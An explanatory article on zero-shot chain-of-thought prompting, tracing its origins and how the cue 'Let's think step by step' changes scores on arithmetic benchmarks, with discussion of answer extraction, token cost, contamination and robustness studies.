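# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting and its effect on arithmetic and symbolic reasoning benchmarks

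## What is zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, and where did it come from?

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers a question. The user adds a short cue to the question, usually "Let's think step by step", and gives no solved examples.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which named the method, illustrates it with a problem about a juggler who has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, half of the golf balls are blue, and the question is how many blue golf balls there are. When the prompt ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", OpenAI's model GPT-3 answered 8, the total number of golf balls. When it ended instead with "Let's think step by step", the model first worked out that there were 8 golf balls and then that half of these, 4, were blue. The paper also includes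 failures, such as a question about two amounts of sugar, 0.625 and 0.25 of a scoop, where the model wrote after the same cue that the amounts were equal and gave the difference as 0.

### Terms

A language model is a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is, and can therefore continue a text it receives. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The user supplies the initial text, called the prompt. *Generation, In-Context Learning, and Reasoning with LLMs* (Minervini, 2024) explains that the model takes in the sequence of tokens so far, produces one new token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting depends on the model's output becoming part of its input. For example, once the model has written "8 golf balls", it only has to halve the 8.

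At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Kojima and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting no error bars, but the results can still vary by chance with the choice of test questions.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The 17 models in the 2022 tests ranged from 0.3 billion parameters to 540 billion, the size of Google's PaLM. The largest of the original GPT-3 models has 175 billion. Pretraining sets the parameters by having the model predict the next token across a large amount of text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on examples of a particular task. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many kinds of requests, after which the model tends to do what a user asks rather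 than just continue the text. Most of the 2022 results come from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3 whose size OpenAI did not publish.

Prompting does not change a model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no solved examples, while a standard few-shot prompt puts several examples before the question, each with only its answer. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its final answer, and a direct answer is one given without that reasoning. Zero-shot chain-of-thought (zero-shot CoT) prompting adds a cue such as "Let's think step by step" to a zero-shot prompt. Few-shot chain-of-thought (few-shot CoT) prompting adds worked reasoning to the examples in a few-shot prompt.

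Researchers compare these prompts on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The gain from a chain of thought is accuracy with it minus accuracy with direct answers, in percentage points. A rise from 20% to 30% is a gain of ten points, although the model answers 50% more questions correctly.

### Step-by-step answers before 2022

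GPT-3 users found the effect before academic researchers did. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates the discovery to July 2020, among early users of OpenAI's API and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, when users asked for the answer directly, but they could get it to solve a problem by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. Nobody had predicted this. The journalist Alex Reisner, writing in *The Atlantic* in April 2026, credits gamers on the forum 4chan with the discovery.

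These dialogues needed a lot of human help. In a 2020 forum post, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Zachary Robertson got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers recursively, by taking off the first item and adding up the rest in the same way. Robertson steered the model past a wrong explanation of the first step, then ran two copies of it, one to return the first item and the other to keep the running total. The model still had trouble with larger sums. It is hard to tell from such a session how much of the method came from GPT-3 and how much from the user.

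In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021), Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples in a few-shot prompt mostly do not teach GPT-3 anything. The examples show which of its existing abilities the task calls for, and a well-chosen phrase can do the same. They supported this with a small experiment on French-to-English translation. On the larger of two versions of GPT-3, a prompt with no examples, just the two language names and a colon, scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Ten examples in the format of the original GPT-3 paper scored 27.9. On the smaller version, the ten examples scored higher, 25.1 to 23.5.

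Reynolds and McDonell then applied the idea to reasoning. They pointed out that a model that has to answer in its first token has no room for the scratch work a person would do on paper, so they added a sentence after the question: "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." In one demonstration, they defined f(x) as x times x and asked for f(f(3)), which is 81. GPT-3 wrote out steps, but it gave 27 in the first line, correctly found that f(3) is 9 in the second, and then repeated 27. They warn in the same paper that once a model has committed to an answer, any further reasoning only rationalizes it, which seems to have happened here. They did not test the sentence on any benchmark, so their 2021 paper could not show whether it raised accuracy.

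Other groups trained models to write the steps. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, with solutions in ordinary language. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after they fine-tuned it on these solutions, compared with 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to give only the final answer.

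In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) studied the written steps directly and called them a scratchpad. Much like Reynolds and McDonell, they argued that a direct answer has to come from one forward pass, a single run through the model's layers, which uses the same amount of computation however hard the problem is. They kept the model's architecture unchanged and trained the model to write out the intermediate steps. For example, to teach the sum 29 + 57, they wrote out the schoolbook method: 9 and 7 make 16, so write 6 and carry 1; 2 and 5 and the carried 1 make 8; the answer is 86.

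Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits and then tested them on sums of nine and ten. Models trained on bare answers failed completely on the longer sums, while models trained with a scratchpad improved steadily as model size increased. On evaluating polynomials, a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters got 31.8% right with direct answers and 50.7% with a scratchpad. The scratchpad also helped without fine-tuning, raising the score of a model of 137 billion parameters from 8.8% to 20.1% with only four examples in its prompt. It did not help on every task. When models were trained on only 374 problems to predict the output of real Python programs, direct prediction got 10% right and line-by-line tracing 5%, though more training data later raised the results for tracing.

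Sources disagree on whether a scratchpad and a chain of thought are the same thing. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates them because a scratchpad stores results for later steps to reuse, whereas a chain of thought only lists values in order. This distinction seems weak in practice, because the second step of the juggler's problem reuses the 8 from the first.

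### From eight examples to none

Written steps attracted so much interest because making models larger, which had improved them at most other things, was doing little for problems of this kind. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, concluded that tasks needing more complex mathematical or logical reasoning had benefited little from scale. Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by what they admitted was a naive extrapolation, that even a model fine-tuned to write out full solutions would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. That is about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 has.

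In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues got language models to reason step by step without further training. They wrote eight example problems by hand, each with its reasoning spelled out, and put them in the prompt. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example that gave only an answer, but after an example with worked reasoning it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and got 9. The same eight examples were used for every arithmetic benchmark except a multiple-choice set, which needed its own. Only models of around 100 billion parameters improved. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and did worse than when they answered directly.

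This is few-shot CoT. Wei and colleagues compared their prompt with an ordinary few-shot prompt and reported no zero-shot baseline. Because both prompts contained examples, the comparison could not show whether the examples taught the model to reason or only prompted it to start reasoning. Wei and colleagues took the method as an example of how models "can learn via a few examples", which was the natural reading at the time because GPT-3 had become famous for few-shot prompting.

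In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples in chain-of-thought prompts with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step". They used the same sentence on 12 datasets covering arithmetic, commonsense questions, symbol puzzles and other logical tasks. A second prompt extracted a final answer that a program could mark. Their headline result is for MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems that take more than one step. On these, text-davinci-002 got 17.7% right when prompted to answer directly and 78.7% right with the added sentence.

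The sentence was less new than the result. Kojima and colleagues credit Reynolds and McDonell, but say that they treated their prompt as specific to one task. That is not quite fair, because Reynolds and McDonell labelled the prompt generic and also used it on a verbal analogy question from the SAT, the American college entrance test. But they did not score it against a baseline on any task.

Kojima and colleagues claimed that the same sentence, added to the prompt on every task, draws out multi-step reasoning that the model could already do. They did not claim that it beats worked examples, which still gave higher accuracy in their own tests, or that it works on small models, where it had little effect. They measured the sentence's effect on accuracy but inferred that the ability was already there. They word that inference more cautiously in the paper than they do in its title, writing that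 the results "hint" at untapped abilities that simple prompting "may" extract.

The prompt contains no solved problem and the model's parameters are unchanged, so the ability to produce the steps must already have been in the model. This counts against the idea that models pick up the reasoning from the examples in a few-shot prompt, but it does not settle what the ability consists of. A model that had read many worked solutions might reproduce their form, and often their content, without any general capacity to reason. Instruction tuning may have added more such solutions, but Kojima and colleagues point out that the cue also helped the original GPT-3 and PaLM, neither of which had been instruction-tuned. Their only evidence against plain memorization is that the cue helped several models, including on tasks with no arithmetic, which they think makes memorization unlikely. They could not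 investigate further because OpenAI and Google had published too little about the models' training text.

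## How does the procedure get from a question to a scored answer?

Kojima and colleagues called the model twice for every question. In the first call, the model wrote its reasoning. In the second, it received that reasoning and gave a short answer. A program then took one number, letter or word from the short answer and compared it with the correct answer.

### The two calls

The first prompt follows the template "Q: [X]. A: [T]", where X is the question and T is the cue, "Let's think step by step." Because the cue comes after "A:", the model continues an answer that already begins with it. This suited the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. The text the model generates next is the reasoning, Z.

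The second prompt joins the first prompt, Z and an answer trigger, a phrase that the model completes with the answer. Kojima and colleagues chose the trigger to suit the kind of answer. For word problems it was "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", for five-option questions "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and for yes-or-no questions "Therefore, the answer (Yes or No) is". Although the cue is the same for every task, the user still has to know what form the answer will take in order to choose the trigger. Few-shot prompts need no second call, because their examples already show how an answer should end.

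Both calls used greedy decoding, with a limit of 128 tokens per reply (256 for PaLM). If the reasoning hit the limit, the second call still ran, and the model answered from unfinished reasoning.

The second reply can still contain more than the answer, so in the last step, called answer cleansing, a program keeps the first text that fits the expected format. For numbers, it deletes commas and takes the first number, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. For multiple choice, it takes the first capital letter among the options, and for yes-or-no questions, the first "yes" or "no". These rules are crude. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model answered "B, C, and D", and the first-letter rule gives this full credit because B was correct.

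Greedy decoding is also less repeatable in practice than in principle. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the attention backend, the software that carries out one part of a model's computation, and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts. The final answer can still be the same when the text differs. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts twice to a commercial service that did not reproduce its greedy outputs exactly, and the final answers after a chain of thought matched in all 35 pairs.

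### One problem from start to finish

The strings below follow the templates for an invented word problem, with replies of the kind a capable model would write.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| First prompt | Q: A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 29 rolls. How many rolls remain? A: Let's think step by step. |
| Reasoning (Z) | There are 4 trays with 12 rolls each, so the baker has 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. The baker sells 29, so 48 − 29 = 19 rolls remain. |
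| Second prompt | Q: A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 29 rolls. How many rolls remain? A: Let's think step by step. There are 4 trays with 12 rolls each, so the baker has 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. The baker sells 29, so 48 − 29 = 19 rolls remain. Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is |
| Second reply | 19 rolls. |
| After cleansing | 19 |
| Prompt for a direct answer | Q: A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 29 rolls. How many rolls remain? A: The answer (arabic numerals) is |

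The first-number rule works here only because it is applied to the output of the second call. It would return 4, the number of trays, if it were applied to the reasoning. The second prompt already contains 19, so the model only has to copy it. If the token limit had cut the reasoning off after "48 rolls", the model would have had to subtract 29 without writing out any steps, which amounts to answering an easier problem directly.

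The last row shows why the baseline also needs a trigger. After a bare "A:", the model might restate the question, and the program would then take 4 as the answer. The model might also start working through the problem instead of answering directly. Ending the prompt with "The answer (arabic numerals) is" makes a number the natural next word.

### The method as probabilities

In symbols, the model first samples its reasoning and then samples an answer given that reasoning:

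Z ~ p(Z | X, T)

Y ~ p(Y | X, T, Z)

Y is the answer, and the bar means "given". Greedy decoding makes both draws deterministic. The two lines differ only in the text that the model conditions on.

The overall probability of an answer is a sum over every chain the model could have written:

p(Y | X, T) = Σ<sub>Z</sub> p(Z | X, T) · p(Y | X, T, Z)

Jin, Liu and Tan (2024), in *Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Guided by Evolutionary Algorithms in Large Language Models*, omit the sum from this equation, so their right-hand side is strictly the probability of one chain together with its answer. The difference matters because the procedure follows only one chain. Suppose on the baker's problem the model has a 40% chance of writing a chain that leaves out the sale and ends at 48, and a 30% chance of writing each of two chains that subtract correctly and end at 19. The answer 19 has a total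 probability of 60%, but greedy decoding returns 48 if it follows the most likely chain.

Self-consistency estimates the sum over reasoning chains by sampling many chains and taking the most common answer. Kojima and colleagues report that it raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K with the cue from 43.0% to 70.1%. A single greedy chain can therefore understate how often a model's reasoning leads to the right answer.

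The second line contains the question, X, as well as the reasoning, Z, so the model could in principle work out the answer from the question and ignore the reasoning. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning produced it.

The notation leaves out the answer trigger, although the model also conditions on it. Kojima and colleagues tested its effect by repeating their experiments with triggers that did not name an answer format. They used "The answer is" for direct answers and "Therefore, the answer is" after the reasoning. On MultiArith, this change raised accuracy with direct answers by 5.0 points but hardly changed accuracy with the cue, so the cue's gain over direct answers fell from 61.0 points to 56.6.

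On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for several facts, changing the trigger turned the cue's 42.1-point gain into a 2.0-point loss. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.3% for direct answers and fell from 54.8% to 52.3% for answers with the cue. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% score probably reflects replies in which the program found no usable "yes" or "no". The baseline for the coin-flip puzzles is similarly sensitive to the trigger.

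### One text, three scores

The rule for extracting the answer can change a score even when the model's text stays the same. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, once on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and scored the replies with three different rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after "####", the marker that GSM8K's own solutions place before the answer, gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign gave 54.59%, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

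The highest and lowest scores are almost 36 points apart, more than the 30 points that the cue added for text-davinci-002 on the same benchmark. Comparing two prompts is therefore reliable only if the same rule extracts answers equally well from both sets of replies. Kojima and colleagues applied the same cleansing to direct answers and to answers after the cue, but the same rule can still fail more often on one set, as it did on StrategyQA.

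### The single-call form

Researchers now usually call the model once. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) follows the question with "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}." The reasoning cue is now in the user's request instead of at the start of the model's answer, which works because current models are instruction-tuned. The request for a box replaces the answer trigger. In LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, \boxed{} draws a frame around a result. The command rarely appears by accident, so a program can find it easily.

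This saves a call, but the score now depends on whether the model follows the requested format. Ariel and colleagues scored every reply in two ways. Strict scoring accepted only a correct answer in the required box, while content scoring also accepted a correct answer written in another form. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, one model's accuracy with a chain of thought was 77.1 points higher under content scoring. Three of the paper's authors checked 215 replies that only content scoring had accepted and judged 98.1% of them correct.

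Formatting failures can also inflate the measured gain when they occur mostly in direct answers. When Ariel and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-122B for only the final answer on GSM8K, it usually wrote a bare number, typically three tokens long, without the box. Its direct answers scored 11.4% under strict scoring and 40.2% under content scoring. With the cue, it scored about 97% under both, so the gain was 85.4 points under strict scoring and 56.8 under content scoring.

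Many evaluators therefore give the program several patterns to try in order. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) does this for GSM8K. Its program looks for "####", then a box, then "the answer is", and finally takes the last standalone number in the reply. Fewer than 0.1% of replies were unreadable, so the program nearly always found a number, though not necessarily the right one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) uses a four-level parser and reports that it succeeds on 98.7% of replies. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a second model, gpt-4o-mini, reads each multiple-choice reply and names the letter, with pattern matching as a fallback.

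In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) returned to a second call, giving the model its original prompt and its own output, followed by "Answer:". They compared this method with five extraction rules on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 beat the 32-billion one by 83.8% to 82.1% when each was scored with its best rule, but trailed it by 85.0% to 87.1% with the second call. In a sample of 300 cases where the two methods disagreed, people's reading of the reasoning matched the second call far more often.

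However, part of the improvement may come from the second call producing answers for reasoning that never reached a conclusion, rather than from better reading. Jo and colleagues also acknowledge that the second call's answer sometimes contradicts one the model had already stated.

A single call has no such fallback when a reply is too long. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different token limits. At 1,024 tokens, the model scored 93.18%, and only 0.2% of replies hit the limit. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of replies hit the limit and the score fell to 51.55%. At 128 tokens, the limit Kojima and colleagues set, the score was 4.85%. Most replies in the 2022 samples are only a few sentences long, so the 128-token limit did less harm then.

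### What the written steps cost

Verma measured an average of about 290 tokens per GSM8K reply from Qwen3-8B, and *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports 234.7 tokens per problem for a Qwen model on 300 GSM8K problems. A bare answer takes about three tokens, so Verma's average adds roughly 287 tokens per question, or 379,000 over the whole test set.

Longer replies take more time because a model writes one token at a time. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports 9.7 milliseconds per chain-of-thought token on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, a 290-token reply takes 2.8 seconds and a three-token reply takes 0.03 seconds. Answering all 1,319 questions one at a time would take about 62 minutes with reasoning steps and 38 seconds without them. Faster hardware and batching shorten both times. In the deployed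 system described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026), chain of thought added about two seconds to the average response. Response time rose linearly with the number of output tokens but had no significant link to prompt length.

The price also depends mostly on output. *LatentRAG* (2026) notes that OpenAI typically charges about six times as much for an output token as for an input token. If a GSM8K question and its instruction take 80 input tokens, a direct three-token answer costs as much as 80 + 3 × 6 = 98 input tokens. A 290-token answer with the steps costs as much as 80 + 290 × 6 = 1,820 input tokens, about 19 times as much. The original two-call procedure would add another three-token answer and a second prompt of about 380 tokens, since the model has to process the question and its own reasoning again. This would raise the cost by about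 400 input tokens, or a fifth.

Response length varies widely between problems and models. On one problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Ariel and colleagues got 218 tokens from a Qwen3 model with the cue and 12 when they started the answer for the model and cut it short. When they asked for only the final answer, the model still showed its working and wrote 84 tokens. Reasoning models write far more. Struppek and colleagues measured about 4,400 tokens per MATH-500 question from Qwen3 32B with its thinking mode on, which would take 43 seconds even at 9.7 milliseconds per token.

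## How much does the cue raise scores on arithmetic word problems?

In the 2022 tests, the cue raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 61 points on one set of arithmetic word problems and lowered it by almost three on another. The sets differ mainly in how many calculations each problem requires. Current models solve most of these problems, so the scores for text-davinci-002 and PaLM are now of historical interest.

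### Six benchmarks

Kojima and colleagues used six sets of word problems. Five ask for a number, and the sixth, AQuA-RAT, is multiple choice with five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. The table gives the accuracy of text-davinci-002 in percent, with a shortened sample problem from each set.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sample problem | Direct answer | With the cue | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
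| AddSub | 395 | Sandy grew 6 carrots and Sam grew 3. How many in total? | 72.2 | 69.6 | −2.6 |
| SingleEq | 508 | A spaceship makes trips of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 light-years. How far is that in all? | 74.6 | 78.0 | +3.4 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | Seven baskets each hold 10 red and 2 green peaches. How many green peaches are there? | 58.8 | 62.1 | +3.3 |
| AQuA-RAT | 254 | How many litres does a tank of 8 m × 6 m × 2.5 m hold? | 22.4 | 33.5 | +11.1 |
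| GSM8K | 1,319 | A plane costs $150,000, its hangar $5,000 a month and its fuel twice that. What does the first year cost? | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 |
| MultiArith | 600 | Adam buys 2 boxes of chocolates and 5 of caramels, with 4 pieces in each. How many pieces is that? | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |

Kojima and colleagues describe SingleEq and AddSub as easier sets that need no multi-step calculation, and the other four as multi-step. This grouping is rough. The spaceship problem takes two additions, while the SVAMP problem takes one multiplication and is tricky only because it mentions irrelevant red peaches. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps.

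### The gain follows the number of steps

Without the cue, the model answered 59% to 75% of problems correctly on AddSub, SingleEq and SVAMP, where one calculation is often enough, and 10% to 22% on the other three. The cue therefore had the most room to raise scores where a direct answer would have to fit several calculations into a few tokens.

The small changes at the top of the table may be due to chance. With the cue, the model answered about 10 fewer questions correctly on AddSub and about 17 more on SingleEq. The SingleEq gain also disappeared when Kojima and colleagues used the answer trigger that doesn't specify a format, with both prompts scoring 78.7%. They list SVAMP among the sets where the cue did substantially better, which overstates a gain of 3.3 points.

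On easy problems, writing more also gives the model more chances to make mistakes. In one AddSub problem, the model had to find how much Melanie spent on three video games when she already owned four. After the cue, it correctly added the prices to get $22.58, then subtracted 4 for the games she owned and answered $18.58. Kojima and colleagues found the same problem on MultiArith, where the model sometimes reached the right answer and then changed it by taking further steps.

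The number of steps does not fully explain how much the cue helps. GSM8K problems take more steps than MultiArith problems, yet the cue raised scores on them by half as many points. It roughly quadrupled the number of correct answers on both, but GSM8K started lower. Longer chains also have more places to fail. If a model got each step right 90% of the time, it would solve 81% of two-step problems and 43% of eight-step ones. In one GSM8K question, a boy with 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the model must find the chance of drawing a water card. It correctly found that 32 water cards were left, but used 32 as the size of the whole collection and answered 70% instead of 33%.

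### PaLM and self-consistency

Kojima and colleagues repeated the test on the largest version of PaLM. The cue raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%, nearly the same gain as for text-davinci-002. On MultiArith, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 66.1%.

Each of these runs followed a single greedy chain. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency, which replaces that chain with a majority vote over many sampled ones:

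answer = argmax<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> 1(a<sub>i</sub> = a)

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the answer from chain i, and 1(a<sub>i</sub> = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes. The vote depends only on the final answers, so two chains that reach 19 by different reasoning count equally.

Wang and colleagues prompted PaLM with worked examples rather than the cue, sampled 40 chains per question, and took the most common answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its chain lowered accuracy to 59.9%. Adjusting those probabilities for length gave 74.1%, no better than an unweighted vote. The adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for every chain, so they barely helped distinguish right chains from wrong ones.

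Kojima and colleagues found that PaLM scored 70.1% on GSM8K and 89.0% on MultiArith when they combined the cue with voting and gave no worked examples. On GSM8K, voting added 27 points, almost as much as the cue had, so the rise from 12.5% to 70.1% is the combined effect of both methods.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting works because a large enough sample will almost always return the right answer if more than half of the chains reach it. Even 30% can be enough if the wrong answers are scattered. For example, if the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, about 12 out of 40 chains will give the right answer and about three will give each wrong one. The guide also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of chains, but for any one question this holds only if the right answer is the most common. If a model misreads a question the same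 way in half of its chains, adding chains only makes voting more likely to return the wrong answer. Sampling 40 chains also takes about 40 times as many output tokens as sampling one.

### Memorized questions

Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training text, is an unlikely explanation for the 2022 gain on GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2021, and Kojima and colleagues note that the fine-tuning data for text-davinci-002 ran only to June 2021. If the pretraining text also ended before October, the model was not trained on the test questions. MultiArith dates from 2015 and could well have been in the training text, but a model that had memorized its answers should have got more than 17.7% right when asked for them directly. Memorized worked solutions are harder to rule out, because they would help only when the model writes out steps.

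In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested later models for contamination by commissioning a new benchmark, GSM1k. People wrote its problems without help from any language model. The researchers asked for the same mix of step counts as in GSM8K, had other people solve each problem independently, and discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

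They also checked whether the two sets were equally hard. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may even be slightly easier.

The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test questions also tended to drop more (rank correlation 0.36), which suggests partial memorization, though the correlation is weak. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so even a model that had overfitted to GSM8K could solve problems it hadn't memorized.

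*DCR* (2025), a method for estimating contamination, gives a much worse result for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a contamination score of 36.1% on GSM8K and accuracy adjusted down to 38.0%. This is hard to reconcile with *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and counted logical errors separately from arithmetic errors. Qwen2.5-7B made only about 1% more logical errors on the changed problems, compared with 6% more for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Results on new or altered problems deserve more weight than an adjustment formula because they directly test whether a model can solve problems it has not seen.

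### Changed names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They set rules to keep the answers sensible and generated 50 versions of each question. They tested 25 models with a prompt that put eight worked examples before the question and ended with "Let's think step by step". They also wrote harder versions, some with two extra clauses that change the calculation and some with a clause meant to be irrelevant.

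| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |

Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

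The new names and numbers provide weak evidence for that conclusion. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that scores on sets of 100 questions vary a good deal by chance. A model that averages 88% correct will typically score about three points above or below that on any one set.

The new questions also seem to contain harder arithmetic. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original total was 62 toys and the new range is 100 to 500. The blog post estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time, against 86.6% with smaller, more realistic numbers. That 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark, although one template may not represent the other 99.

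Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that did not treat the 50 versions of each question as independent. Only 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions. The new questions also contain larger numbers, and when the researchers controlled for this, the drop was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of four reworded prompts. They interpreted only two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, as relying purely on learned patterns. All of the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

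Mirzadeh and colleagues respond to the blog post in a later version of their paper. They accept that the drops they reported are not significant under its assumptions, but they reject those assumptions and doubt that more testing would add much.

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that arithmetic errors rise consistently as the numbers in GSM8K problems grow. Długosz and colleagues do not count this as a failure of reasoning, though that depends on how reasoning is defined. When they asked models to write a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic, the effect of number size disappeared. But a model that sets up a problem correctly and then multiplies wrongly still gets the wrong answer, so its benchmark score with the cue reflects both skills.

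### Irrelevant sentences

The larger drops in the last column of the table are harder to dismiss as noise. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) had found the same weakness earlier in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, where adding irrelevant sentences to grade-school problems dramatically reduced accuracy. Self-consistency and an instruction to ignore irrelevant information each reduced the damage. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, used a benchmark that let them control the strength of the distraction and found that distractors affected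 both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that much of the drop came from badly chosen clauses. It reran the experiment on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the rerun used new clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 questions. At first, the drop was almost the same as in the 2024 paper. But on the 117 questions whose added clause GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. One of the excluded clauses said that three of a player's baskets had been reviewed and confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change the total.

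GPT-4o was in both experiments, so newer training cannot explain its recovery, which supports the view that many of the clauses were ambiguous. However, 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points, and the two models that audited the clauses often disagreed. The audit may also be circular, because if a language model removes every clause it finds confusing, the remaining questions will be those that language models handle well.

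Some of the original failures were also simple mistakes. One question gave the current prices of school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of the correct $291.

### Wrong answer keys

Some answers on these benchmarks are marked wrong because the question or the answer key is flawed. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) tested several leading models on samples from 15 benchmarks, and the researchers inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. Out of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one. That is about 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction puts the error rate at 5%. One of the removed questions starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty.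 They also removed 27 of 300 SVAMP questions, 9 of 109 from SingleEq and 3 of 174 from MultiArith. The true counts could be higher, because this method misses any flawed question on which all the models agree with the answer key.

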